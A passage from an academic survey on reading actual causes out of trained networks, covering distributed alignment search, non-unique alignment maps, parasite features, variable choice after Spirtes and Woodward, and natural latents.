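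A variable read out of a trained network can be a quantity the network uses to compute its output or a fact about the world that its activations represent, and the two are easy to confuse. In the tabletop robot's world model, the first could be a direction in the latent state that changes the predicted fall when someone resets it, and the second could be whether the blue block touches the glass.

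The network's own variables are much easier to study. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) points out that in one sense we know all the low-level causal facts about a network, because we have its weights and activations. We can also set any activation to any value and rerun the same input, which we can't do with the weather or an economy. It is hard, though, to choose a few meaningful variables that summarise a very large number of activations.

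These experiments show what causes the model's prediction, which may differ from what causes the glass to fall. If resetting some direction makes the model predict that the glass will stay on the table, that direction represents "the blue block hits the glass" only if it takes the right value in the right situations and the model's dynamics match those of the objects on the table. That match should not be assumed, because in Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's tests, none of three current systems solved its task by faithfully modelling the dynamics. The network's variables may be enough to explain why the robot chose to push, but they must also correspond to variables in the world to establish whether the push knocked over the glass.

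### Distributed alignment search

Causal abstraction, the theory of when a simpler model summarises a more detailed one, also applies when the detailed model is a neural network. An alignment map matches the network's activations to the variables of a proposed algorithm. The algorithm abstracts the network under that map if intervening on a variable and intervening on the matching activations always lead to the same output.

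The standard test is an interchange intervention. We run the network on a base input and on a source input, replace some activations in the base run with those from the source run, and let the computation finish. We then make the corresponding swap in the algorithm and compare the outputs.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a tiny network that computes "x₁ and x₂", where each input is 0 or 1. It has two hidden units:

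- h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
- h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The output is true if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1. The proposed algorithm stores x₁ in one variable and x₂ in another, then combines them.

We can test whether h₁ is the network's variable for x₁ by using (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. The algorithm takes x₁ = 1 from the source, keeps x₂ = 1 from the base, and returns true. The network takes h₁ = 0.60 from the source and keeps h₂ = 0.94 from the base. Their sum is 1.54, so the network returns false, and h₁ fails the test. But this is the only mismatch among the 16 possible pairs of base and source, so h₁ scores 94% even though it mixes the two inputs.

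The hidden units are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees. If we undo the rotation, swap the first coordinate and rotate again, the sum is 1.88 and the network returns true. All 16 pairs now match. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) explains that such rotations are useful in general because networks often spread a variable across overlapping directions instead of keeping it in particular neurons.

Distributed alignment search learns the rotation from data:

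1. Propose an algorithm, then choose a layer of the network and the number of dimensions for each variable.
2. Draw many combinations of base and source inputs, and compute the algorithm's output after each swap.
3. Rotate the network's activations, swap the chosen dimensions, rotate back and let the network finish.
4. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent to bring the network's outputs closer to the algorithm's, leaving the network's weights unchanged.
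5. Calculate the interchange-intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

Geiger and colleagues tried this on a network that received two pairs of objects and had to output "true" if both pairs matched or neither did. An algorithm with one variable for each pair's equality reached 100% accuracy, while the best alignment with individual neurons reached 73%. An algorithm that stored only the identity of the first object stayed close to 50%, which is chance level.

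They also studied a language model that judged whether one sentence implies another. The search found a perfect match for a variable recording whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". But a further search split this representation almost perfectly into the identities of the two words, so the network had stored the words rather than the relation between them. An apparent variable for "the blue block touches the glass" could similarly be a record of the two objects' positions, in which case holding it fixed would also fix those positions.

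### An interchange intervention tests for a witness

An interchange intervention can carry out the main test in the modified Halpern–Pearl definition. The source is the actual case, in which the robot pushed and the glass fell, and the base is the same case without the push. Running the model on the base changes the candidate cause, and swapping in activations from the source holds those activations at their actual values. If the model then does not predict a fall, the swapped activations are a witness, and the push is an actual cause of the fall within the model.

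The alignment map determines which activations stay fixed during the swap, so two maps can lead to different verdicts for the same network. How often this can happen depends on which maps the investigator allows.

### Unrestricted maps fit any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, allow the map to be any invertible function of a layer's activations. They prove that any algorithm for a task then abstracts any network that meets five conditions:

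- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers swaps of values that some input could produce, which are the swaps researchers use in practice. Roughly, each input can be identified from its activations, so the map can assign it the values that the algorithm's variables would have. Many swaps create combinations of values that no input produces, but the map can send each such combination to activations that lead to the output the algorithm requires. The third condition guarantees that such activations exist.

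Suppose a network takes pictures of Suzy and Billy as input and correctly predicts that the bottle shatters if either child throws. The table gives two algorithms for this task. ST and BT record whether Suzy and Billy throw.

| Assumption | Inner variable | Bottle shatters if | Cause when both throw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suzy's rock arrives first | Billy's hit := BT and not ST | ST or Billy's hit | Suzy's throw |
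| Billy's rock arrives first | Suzy's hit := ST and not BT | BT or Suzy's hit | Billy's throw |

Both algorithms always give the right output, so if the network meets the other conditions, the same network has an alignment map with 100% accuracy for each. Under one map, if we take a run in which only Billy throws and swap in "Billy's rock doesn't hit" from the run in which both throw, the network no longer predicts shattering. Under the other map, the corresponding experiment shows that Billy's throw was the cause.

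The experiments go further than the theorem because they include networks that cannot do the task. On the task with two pairs of objects, flexible maps reached more than 80% accuracy on randomly initialised networks. Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on sentences in which one named person gives something to another and the model must name the recipient. The algorithm had a variable for the order of the names, and flexible maps reached 100% accuracy on randomly initialised models.

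These maps worked on new sentences but failed when those sentences contained names absent from the maps' training data. A map that only memorises can therefore fail on sufficiently different inputs, and an investigator should test for this.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations of networks small enough for an exhaustive search. Their main example was a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computed the XOR of two inputs.

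They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that reproduce its behaviour on their own. They found 85 perfect circuits, and the neurons in each could be interpreted as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways on average. They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched the algorithms' variables. Both algorithms fitted, with 159 perfect mappings in total.

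The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, but not to one. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

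Méloux and colleagues discuss whether having many explanations matters if every one predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. For actual causation, the answer depends on the question. Changing either input of an xor always changes the output, so each input is a but-for cause in all of the roughly 45,700 explanations. But if the network computes "or" and both inputs are true, neither input passes the but-for test. The two bottle algorithms both compute "or" from the kinds of gates that Méloux and colleagues considered, but they lead to different verdicts about the cause.

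### Restricting the map

One reply is to allow only linear maps, as distributed alignment search does with its rotations. Sutter and colleagues recommend this if there is reason to believe the network encodes the relevant variables linearly. In their experiments, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only on a fully trained Pythia model, and the maps' accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance during training. This suggests that the maps' accuracy reflects something the network has learned. But there is growing evidence that networks encode some variables nonlinearly, and a linear map could miss those.

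Linear maps can also find variables that the network does not use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) take a language model that makes verbs agree with singular or plural subjects and add a neuron that has no effect on the output. The neuron equals −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones. An alignment search might pick the direction halfway between this neuron and the direction that controls the verb. Copying the value along that halfway direction from a sentence about a woman into one about a man then changes the neuron by 1 and shifts the activation along the verb direction by 1 towards the plural. As a result, the model appears to use gender to choose between "is" and "are".

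They prove that an invertible linear map can create such a feature whenever one direction separates the inputs, another steers the output, and the inputs are clustered tightly enough. A similar theorem with stricter conditions covers rotations. They also found these features in real models, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. In Llama 3.1-8B, a map found an apparent variable for carrying a one in two-digit addition. Removing the two dimensions involved reduced the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so they could control the answer but the model hardly needed them. (Networks sometimes compensate for missing parts, so this is strong evidence but not proof.)

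A parasite feature could wrongly serve as a witness. Holding it fixed might make the predicted fall disappear, even though the model does not normally use it to predict falls. The investigator would then blame the push for the wrong reason, as in the earlier example where an invented variable led to a robot being blamed for a glass that the wind knocked over.

Even if every direction carries information that the network uses, different rotations can give different verdicts. In the tabletop model from the section on trained world models, the verdict on the push depends on which direction the swap holds at its actual value. Without the push, the glass stands only if that direction is within 22.5 degrees of the blue block's, which is true of a quarter of all possible directions. An algorithm written in the true variables and one written in variables rotated by 45 degrees would both score 100%,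 each with its own rotation, but the push is a cause only in the first.

Penalising complexity could favour the true variables here, since they give a simpler rule for when the glass falls. But nobody has a principled way to weigh a map's complexity against its accuracy. Sutter and colleagues note that researchers never settled the same question in an older debate about probes, which are models trained to read a variable from a network's activations. Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity is enough, and ask whether one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) recommends several checks, including interventions on several variables at once, but says they only reduce the risk of contrived maps.

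### Many circuits for one mechanism

Some of the apparent multiplicity may be superficial. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for copying a sequence from five Pythia models, some with common tokens and others with rare ones. The circuits contained different connections, but connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The tests did detect real differences in six small models trained to follow two different rules.

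So two circuits can look different while performing the same computation, and counting circuits may overstate the disagreement. The problem for actual causation remains, because the study did not examine features inside a component, and a witness may well be such a feature. The two bottle algorithms also differ in what the variables are, not only in which connections carry them.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) presents a way to test, without first finding an interpretation, whether two networks share one. The method creates variants of each network by altering parts that don't matter for the task, then checks whether a network's representations are closer to those of its own variants than to those of the other network. The score, called congruity, is high when closeness doesn't distinguish the two networks.

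One experiment used six algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, with 100 networks generated for each algorithm. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. The four algorithms that sort the list had an average congruity of 0.43 with one another but 0.01 with the two that count. In pretrained models that had to name the recipient in a sentence, average congruity was 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family and 0.13 between the two families, which agrees with earlier studies of their circuits.

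This method is useful for finding large differences between algorithms, but it measures closeness by how well a linear map converts one network's representations into the other's. The true and rotated tabletop variables are related by a linear map, so the method would score them as identical even though they lead to opposite verdicts on the push.

### Whether separately trained networks agree

If separately trained networks always learned the same variables, an investigator could at least rule out the training run as the source of a verdict. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, work out how closely two representations must agree for the same abstractions to hold in both. They consider abstractions that match each variable of an algorithm to one block of latent coordinates. Every such abstraction remains valid if a change of representation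 transforms each block separately and invertibly and then reorders the coordinates, provided that the match between blocks and variables is updated too. Any other change invalidates at least one abstraction, though a particular one may still hold. If every block has just one coordinate, the safe changes are exactly those that transform each coordinate separately and invertibly and then reorder the coordinates.

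In a small synthetic experiment, interventions transferred between separately trained autoencoders had approximately their intended effects. These autoencoders had a structure designed to keep the blocks apart. Other networks may not have such a structure, and Locatello and colleagues' experiments already showed how much the random seed can matter.

Researchers often interpret large language models with sparse autoencoders, which express a network's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used different random seeds to train dictionaries of about 131,000 features on the same part of Llama 3 8B. Only 30% of the features were shared between seeds. The language model was identical each time, so the disagreement came entirely from the autoencoders.

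Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, report greater stability for GPT-2. They trained 96 dictionaries with different seeds, and on average a feature had about a 75% chance of reappearing in another dictionary. Many features reappeared nearly every time, and a smaller group almost never did. The unstable features spanned much the same subspace in each run, but each dictionary divided it along different axes. This resembles the rotation ambiguity in LeJEPA.

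The unstable features had little effect on the model's predictions on average, but they were also active less often, and an actual-cause verdict may depend on a rare event. The rule for counting two features as the same is also loose for this purpose. It lets their directions differ by up to about 46 degrees, while in the tabletop model an error of more than 22.5 degrees reverses the verdict.

For world models, the most direct evidence comes from Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*. They trained predictors on top of fixed image encoders in five simulated environments and measured whether two predictors placed the same states close together. Predictors using three transformer encoders (DINOv2, SigLIP and MAE) were fairly similar to one another, and those using SigLIP and MAE became more similar during training. A predictor using ResNet, a convolutional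 encoder, stayed clearly different.

They also joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another, with a small trained network to translate between them. The table shows how often plans made with the combined model succeeded.

| First three layers | Last three layers | Maze task | Wall task |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | SigLIP | 90% | 62% |
| SigLIP | DINOv2 | 76% | 64% |
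| DINOv2 | MAE | 84% | 42% |
| SigLIP | MAE | 88% | 50% |
| MAE | DINOv2 | 74% | 2% |
| MAE | SigLIP | 72% | 0% |

Li and colleagues attribute the failures in the wall task mainly to the MAE model's weaker planning there. The successes show that different predictors can contain much of the same information, but not that they share variables, because the translating network is nonlinear and could undo a mixing of the variables. The similarity measure can't show this either, because a rotation can mix the variables while leaving every state's neighbours unchanged.

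This research builds on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) summarises as the idea that larger networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality. How much they converge depends on how agreement is defined. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds that relations between items are robustly similar across vision and language models, but that the similarity is much weaker under stricter measures of distance. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that rival claims about convergence use different criteria, and that convergence beyond local neighbourhoods is still an open question.

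Some of the similarity also has nothing to do with learning. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models with random weights scored 0.864 on a common measure of similarity to one another, while trained models scored 0.612. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports results compatible with convergence that depends on architecture, but leaves the question open. Even strong convergence would not prove that the networks' variables match the world's. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) points out that the evidence fits the weaker claim that networks trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

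### Reporting the map with the verdict

Because the alignment map can decide the verdict, an investigator who reads a cause out of a network should also report the map, including the proposed algorithm, the layer, the number of dimensions for each variable and the class of maps allowed. In the tabletop example, "a rotation with 100% accuracy" describes both the map that makes the push a cause and the map that doesn't, so a reader would also need to know which direction the investigator held fixed.

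A verdict may depend on a single swap, so overall accuracy is not enough to support it. In the network that computed "x₁ and x₂", the wrong variable scored 94% and failed only when the source was (1, 1) and the base (0, 1). An investigator asking about the case in which both inputs were 1 might need that swap. The result of each swap that the verdict relies on is therefore worth reporting, as is whether the network still works normally without the feature. If another map in the same class fits equally well and reverses the verdict, the experiments on the network have not determined the cause.

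## Whether there is a correct set of variables to recover

An identifiability theorem usually assumes that certain variables generated the data and proves that a learner can recover them. It gives no reason to believe that the world has only one correct set of variables. If two sets describe a scene equally well but lead to opposite verdicts on who broke a bottle, recovering one of them does not settle who broke it.

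### Two particles described in two ways

Spirtes (2007), in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, examines this assumption with a very simple system. Two particles have positions P₁ and P₂ along a line and stay where they are unless someone moves them. Across many such pairs, the two positions are independent. Spirtes then describes the same system with two other variables:

- C = 2P₁ + P₂
- D = P₁ + 2P₂

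This loses no information, because P₁ = (2C − D)/3 and P₂ = (2D − C)/3. The laws are just as simple as before, since C and D also keep their values until someone intervenes. The table shows one action from each description.

| Situation | P₁ | P₂ | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any action | 2 | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| Set P₁ to 0, leave P₂ alone | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Set C to 4, leave D alone | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

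Moving only the first particle changes both C and D, while changing only C requires moving both particles. The number of variables an action changes therefore depends on the description. Setting P₁ to 0 is a perfect intervention on one variable in the first description. In the second, it sets C to P₂ and D to 2P₂, so the new values depend on the second particle's position.

The causal Markov assumption seems to favour the positions over C and D. It implies that variables with no causal connection are independent. But if each position has a variance of 1, C and D have a correlation of 0.8, although neither affects the other and they have no hidden common cause. Spirtes argues that the positions cannot be a common cause of C and D, because C and D describe the same facts at the same moment in different terms.

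But this test doesn't single out the positions if they are Gaussian. Spirtes notes that infinitely many sets of variables satisfy the assumption in linear Gaussian systems. This is the same rotation problem that arises in independent component analysis.

### A one-way system that becomes a loop

Redescribing a system can also change its causal graph. In another of Spirtes's examples, A affects B but not the reverse. The equations are A := e₁ and B := 3A + e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are constant background conditions and each effect takes one time step. Let C = 2A + B and D = A + 2B, so that 3A = 2C − D. Substituting gives:

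- C := 2C − D + (2e₁ + e₂)
- D := 4C − 2D + (e₁ + 2e₂)

The values on the right come from the previous time step. Each variable now affects the other. If e₁ = 1 and e₂ = 0, the original system settles at A = 1 and B = 3, and the new one settles at C = 5 and D = 7.

An analyst who ignores the time steps can apply the modified Halpern–Pearl definition directly to A and B, but the loop between C and D means the background conditions are no longer guaranteed to determine every value.

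Spirtes concludes that the "wrong" variables make causal inference much harder because they produce more arrows, loops and correlated background conditions. When he wrote, nobody knew of a reliable algorithm for systems with both loops and correlated background conditions. This may be a reason to prefer variables that give a simpler graph, but choosing variables only to minimize arrows can remove an effect from the model. For example, a model with the variables A and B − 3A needs no arrow, but it has replaced an effect with a background condition, as the earlier models with independent latents did.

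Eberhardt (2016), in *Green and grue causal variables*, extends Spirtes's result to linear structural equation models in general. These models have the form x := Mx + e, where x is the list of variables, the matrix M contains the strengths of the direct effects, and e contains the error terms. For any invertible matrix T, the redescription y = Tx gives y := (TMT⁻¹)y + Te. The matrices M and TMT⁻¹ have the same eigenvalues, which determine whether repeated updating converges, so the new system reaches an equilibrium whenever the old one does.

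The title refers to "grue", a word the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented to mean roughly "green before a certain date and blue afterwards". Someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need a date to define "green", even though "grue" is the word that seems contrived to us. Similarly, we can define the positions in terms of C and D as easily as we can define C and D in terms of the positions.

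Eberhardt's analysis assumes that the background conditions stay fixed while the system settles. He does not know whether his results hold when new noise enters at each step, as it does in many latent world models. The substitution still works in that case, because it does not require e to be constant.

### Whether the positions are more basic

An obvious objection is that the particles are in different places, so someone can move one without touching the other. Changing C alone requires moving both at the same moment, with the first particle going back exactly two units for every unit the second goes forward. Spirtes accepts that no mechanism could reliably do this to separated particles, because it would need a signal faster than light. He also accepts that this might make the positions the right variables in this case, but gives two reasons why the argument does not help in general.

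His first reply is that a prediction about an intervention does not depend on anyone carrying out the intervention deliberately or reliably. If C changes alone by coincidence, the model with C and D correctly predicts what follows. People also rarely know in advance that an action will change only one variable. Passing a law or giving a drug may change several.

Spirtes also points out that many variables do not occupy separate places. For example, IQ and personality are properties of the same person, and inflation and GDP are properties of the same economy.

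The second reply is more convincing. The first shows that C and D support true predictions, but the positions do too, and what people can reliably do is a sensible basis for choosing between the two sets of variables. On the tabletop, the objection favours separate variables for the red and blue blocks. It gives no basis for dividing the properties of a single block, such as its weight and surface roughness. It also helps little with Suzy's and Billy's rocks, since both hits would happen at the bottle.

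### What counts as changing one variable

Experiments can't settle the choice either. Suppose the particles' positions are independent Gaussians with equal variance, and two laboratories study them. The first has a separate device for moving each particle. The second has one device that changes only the sum of the positions and another that changes only their difference. If both apply the theorem of von Kügelgen and colleagues, the first recovers the positions and the second recovers the sum and difference, up to relabelling. Neither is mistaken, because the theorem's "true variables" are the ones that the available interventions change one at a time.

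Letting the learned model decide which actions count as interventions on a single variable would be circular. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) examines a natural-looking rule under which an action is an intervention on a variable if it changes exactly what the model implies such an intervention would change. An action with unexpected results would then not count as that intervention, so it would not be evidence against the model. The paper proves that under this rule, every causal Bayesian network (a causal graph with probabilities) that fits the passive data also makes valid predictions about interventions, and no experiment could refute it. It also proves that no non-circular rule satisfies all of a set of natural requirements.

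Cohen (2022), in *Towards a Grounded Theory of Causation for Embodied AI*, starts from what an agent can do. He observes that existing frameworks give no rule for choosing variables or for deciding which behaviours count as interventions. He therefore treats an action as a function that turns one complete state of the world into another. His test of a model's accuracy is close to the first condition for a faithful world model, which is that encoding a state and then predicting in the latent space gives the same result as acting and then encoding the new state.

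Cohen gives the example of a robot that arranges dominoes before pushing one. He notes that the order of interventions on independent mechanisms does not matter, while a second intervention on the same variable overwrites the first.

We can try the order test on the particles, starting from P₁ = 2 and P₂ = 3. Setting P₁ and P₂ in either order gives the same result, and so does setting C and D. But if we set P₁ to 0 and then C to 4 while holding D fixed, the particles end up at 2/3 and 8/3. If we set C first, they end up at 0 and 4. We can therefore use the test to tell which actions belong to the same set of variables, but not to choose between the two sets, because both pass. Two robots with different grippers might each learn an accurate model of the same table with different variables.

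### Merged variables and ambiguous interventions

A learned variable may also discard information by merging two quantities. In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines (2004) give a hypothetical example in which LDL cholesterol tends to cause heart disease, HDL cholesterol tends to prevent it, and researchers who don't know about the two kinds measure only total cholesterol.

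| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Chance of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 80% |
| High | High | High | 30% |

Setting total cholesterol to medium could therefore produce a 10% risk or an 80% risk, depending on how someone does it. Spirtes and Scheines call such an intervention ambiguous. A randomised trial of a drug that produced low HDL and high LDL would show an 80% risk, but it would not reveal that another drug could reach the same total with a 10% risk.

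If the two middle rows had the same risk, total cholesterol would have a determinate effect on heart disease. Its effect on another disease that depended only on HDL would still be ambiguous, so a merged variable can be adequate for one outcome but not another.

Ambiguity also affects witnesses, because there is more than one way to hold a merged variable at its actual value. Suppose a network stored only H′ = SH xor BH from the recoded rock-throwing example, and not SH. Suzy's rock has hit and Billy's has not, so H′ = 1. Setting H′ to 0 could mean that both rocks miss, which leaves the bottle whole, or that both hit, which breaks it. Spirtes uses the same construction with two independent yes-or-no variables, and notes that neither interpretation is more natural.

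Merged variables can sometimes be detected from observational data. *Variable Definition and Independent Components* (Casini, Moneta and Capasso, 2021) considers one disease caused by HDL and another caused by LDL. The diseases are independent, but they become dependent among people with the same total cholesterol, which merges HDL and LDL. Standard search methods wrongly infer from this pattern that both diseases cause high cholesterol.

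The proposed remedy is to look for independent sources of variation, which independent component analysis can find if they are not Gaussian. In these models, an ordinary variable has its own source, but total cholesterol varies only because HDL and LDL do. If a variable has no source of its own and the diseases show the pattern described, it must be a merged variable. An engineer could try this test on a learned latent, but encoder noise might look like a separate source and hide the merging.

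### Criteria for choosing variables

The philosopher James Woodward, who analyses causation in terms of possible interventions, assumes that some sets of variables are better than others for causal analysis and proposes criteria for choosing them. One widely supported criterion is that a variable is suitable as a cause only if interventions on it are well defined. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* lists Woodward among the philosophers and practitioners who hold this view.

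The table lists five of the criteria. For each, it gives a way to test whether learned latents meet it and an example of variables that could pass the test without being the ones an investigator wants.

| Criterion | Test on learned latents | Unwanted variables that could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions have unambiguous effects | Reach the same latent value in several ways and compare the outcomes | The sum and difference of two positions, if the model contains both |
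| Each variable can change independently of the others | Look for an action that changes one latent alone | Any mixture that the agent's actions change one variable at a time |
| Causal relations are stable across conditions | Check the model's predictions in new rooms or with new objects | An invertible mixture of all the variables that an outcome depends on |
| There are few causal relations | Count the links between latents | Background conditions in place of effects |
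| Causally unconnected variables are independent | Measure the dependence between latents that have no link or common cause | Rotated Gaussian variables |

All five criteria can be tested to some extent, but testing the first two usually requires actions, or a simulator that can produce the same latent value in different ways. The second is the most relevant to actual causation, because a witness requires holding one fact fixed while something else changes. For example, if a barrier can stop the blue block from touching the glass without affecting the push, a good model should have a variable for that contact that the barrier can change separately from the push.

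Some philosophers may object that letting our abilities guide the choice of variables makes causation too dependent on human beings. Woodward replies that physical facts often explain which quantities we can control. For instance, the physics of gases explains why we can measure and change a gas's pressure but can't do the same for many of the other quantities we could define from its molecules.

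### How subjective the choice is

Halpern and Hitchcock regard the choice of variables as partly subjective, and conclude that judgements of actual causation are too. They imagine several experts explaining a serious traffic accident. An engineer blames the road's design, an educator blames the driver's poor training, a sociologist blames a nearby pub, and a psychologist blames the driver's recent break-up. Halpern and Hitchcock consider all four answers reasonable, since each expert has chosen variables that suit a different interest.

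This kind of subjectivity need not trouble an investigator. If removing any one of the four factors would have prevented the accident, a larger model could include them all as but-for causes, and the experts would disagree only about which cause to mention. But the original and recoded bottle models give different verdicts on whether Suzy's throw alone is a cause, and mentioning more causes does not resolve that difference.

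Halpern and Hitchcock think some choices of variables are unacceptable. In one of their examples, a careless camper will go camping in June unless the forest burns in May, and will start a fire if he goes. Suppose a single variable records whether there was a fire in May, a fire in June or no fire. The model then implies that starting a fire in June would make the camper go camping, which reverses cause and effect. Using separate variables for May and June avoids this mistake.

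They also require that the values of different variables not be logically related. "Martha says hello" and "Martha says hello loudly" should not be separate variables, because no intervention could make the second true and the first false.

Neither test excludes the recoded bottle model. The model correctly predicts the effects of changing the throws or the flight of Suzy's rock. Every combination of SH and H′ is also logically possible, because each corresponds to a combination of SH and BH. An investigator can still object that H′ is hard to change on its own, but that objection relies on Woodward's emphasis on interventions.

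The two views are closer than they seem. Woodward allows that people may study the same system for different purposes, but holds that once someone has stated a purpose precisely, the system determines which variables serve it. If the purpose is to find out whether the push knocked over the glass, those variables include a separate one for the blue block's contact with the glass.

One possible way to avoid the problem is to make causation independent of any particular set of variables, but this would be risky for actual causation. *Variable relativity of causation is good* (2022) describes how Woodward's definition of a cause, which concerns general causal relations, was relative to a set of variables in 2003 but not in 2008. If the same change were made for actual causation, so that an event counted as an actual cause whenever some set of variables made it one, the recoded lamp model would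 be enough to blame a robot for a glass that the wind knocked over.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask which variables two observers can be sure to share, whether or not those variables are uniquely correct. Suppose Alice and Bob have different models but assign the same probabilities to two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. A latent variable Λ in Alice's model is natural if it meets two conditions:

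- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂.

Their standard example is the temperature of a gas in a sealed container at equilibrium. If X₁ and X₂ describe the molecules in two well-separated regions, we can estimate the temperature very accurately from either region alone. Once we know the temperature, we can learn almost nothing more about one region from the details of the other. Temperature is therefore approximately a natural latent.

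Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent Λ is natural, she can calculate it from any latents Bob uses that also satisfy mediation. This is because X₁ and X₂ both contain Λ, and Bob's latents must account for everything X₁ and X₂ have in common.

They also prove the converse, that only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, because X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent given X₁, and he could use X₂ for the same reason. To be sure of a translation in both cases, Alice needs a latent that X₁ and X₂ each determine on their own, which is the redundancy condition. If Alice and Bob both use natural latents for the same X₁ and X₂, each latent is an invertible function of the other.

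### How often natural latents exist

An exact natural latent exists only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂, and X₁ and X₂ are independent given that shared value. A little noise can prevent this. Suppose two sensors each report whether the blue block hit the glass, and each is independently wrong 10% of the time. All four combinations of reports can occur, so the two functions always agree only if both are constant. But conditioning on a constant leaves the reports correlated, so they have no exact natural latent.

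Wentworth and Lorell say that in practice the interesting natural latents are usually approximate. They measure the error in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. If the block hits the glass half the time, one report from either sensor leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about whether it did. The theorem then guarantees only that Bob's latents leave at most twice that, 0.94 bits, which is barely less than the 1 bit of uncertainty with no information at all. If each sensor makes five independent reports, the remaining uncertainty falls to 0.04 bits and the bound to 0.09.

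In a worked example from the paper, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 flips. The second batch nearly determines which side came up more often in the first, leaving 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average. The theorem therefore guarantees that knowing the coin's bias would leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the same result. Most of the uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair.

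These averages are a poor guide to rare events. If the blue block hits the glass once in 1,000 trials, the total uncertainty about whether it hits is only 0.011 bits. Bob's latents could contain no information about these collisions and still satisfy a bound of 0.09 bits. The error would have to be far smaller to support a verdict about one unusual collision.

Wentworth and Lorell do not estimate how common natural latents are. Their other examples are the bias of a die over many rolls and any quantity that stays constant while the rest of a system changes randomly. A brief collision is a less obvious candidate, because it would qualify only if it left clear traces in at least two places.

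### Whether translation gives a shared verdict

A guaranteed translation between two models' latents is not enough for a shared verdict. Suppose that Billy's rock chips and makes a distinctive sound exactly when it hits the bottle, so that BH is a natural latent for the chip and the sound. Alice's model contains SH and BH, while Bob's contains SH and H′ = SH xor BH. Bob's latents satisfy mediation, and the guaranteed translation is BH = SH xor H′. But these are the original and recoded bottle models, so Suzy's throw alone is a cause in Alice's model but not in Bob's.

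Bob could replace H′ with his own natural latent for the chip and the sound. That latent would be an invertible function of BH, so one could hold the same fact fixed in both models. Wentworth and Lorell similarly suggest that, to communicate, people and AI systems should look for natural latents and attach words to them.

A natural latent that contains several quantities may still mix them. Suppose two cameras both show the exact positions of the red and blue blocks and otherwise have unrelated noise. The pair of positions is a natural latent, but so is the pair of their sum and difference. To separate the blocks, Alice and Bob would need observations that depend on one block at a time, such as two cameras that each show only the blue block. DSReg similarly separates latents by the pixels each one affects.

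Even if Alice and Bob share the right variable, they may disagree about its effects, because mediation and redundancy concern only the probabilities of observations. Suppose a glass falls exactly when the blue block hits it, and both happen only when a gust of wind blows. In Alice's model, the gust moves the block and the block knocks over the glass. In Bob's, the gust moves the block and knocks over the glass directly. The models agree on every passive observation and on whether the block hit the glass. But if someone kept the block from hitting the glass during a gust, the glass would stay up in Alice's model and fall in Bob's. Finding out which model is right would require this intervention.

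## Ways to obtain a determinate verdict

An investigator may need a verdict on the robot's push even though several models fit the data and give different verdicts. The five main options are to choose the variables by hand, tie the learned variables to labels or experiments, claim only what every remaining model supports, average over the models, or change the definition of a cause.

### Supplying the variables

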